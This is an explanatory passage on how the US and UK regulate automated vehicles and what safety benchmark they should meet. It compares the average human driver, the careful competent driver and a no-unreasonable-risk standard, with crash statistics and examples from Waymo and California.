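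In the United States, no general federal rule requires a company to prove that its automated driving system is safe before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, while states such as California decide whether to grant permits. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, proposed requiring a safety case.

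Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for approving automated vehicles before use. Its safety principles must aim to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and apply the full Act from the second half of 2027.

### How safe is safe enough?

Even a perfect measurement of risk would not determine how much risk is acceptable. Some people would allow driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average human driver. Their best argument is that more people would die during a delay. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. If cars with a 10% lower death rate had driven all those miles, about 3,300 fewer people would have died. Kalra and Paddock likewise warn that wrongly rejecting a safer technology would prolong the risks from human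 drivers.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, so a sober person who switches to a robotaxi that is slightly safer than average may be taking a greater risk than before. This is the strongest reason to compare the cars with a careful and competent driver, as British law does. Courts also judge human drivers by what a careful person would have done, and the standard for automated cars should arguably be at least as high.

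The higher bar is harder to measure, because no database records the miles of careful drivers separately. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If alcohol-impaired driving makes up only a tiny share of all miles, excluding those crashes would lower the benchmark from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive about 466 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matches the benchmark.

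Both comparisons allow good performance in one place to make up for bad performance in another. The third view is that a car must not pose an unreasonable risk in any specific situation, however safe it is on average. The best argument for this view is fairness, because the people who bear the risk, such as schoolchildren, may gain little from a low average risk. American recall law works this way, which is why Waymo had to correct how its cars behaved around school buses even though the cars had a low injury rate.

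Nobody can prove that a system meets the third standard, taken literally, because nobody can test every situation. Regulators who demanded such proof could keep a life-saving system off the road. The standard works better as a rule for responding to known faults. A regulator can require a low overall crash rate before a fleet expands and still restrict the cars wherever a dangerous pattern appears, as California did on its freeways.
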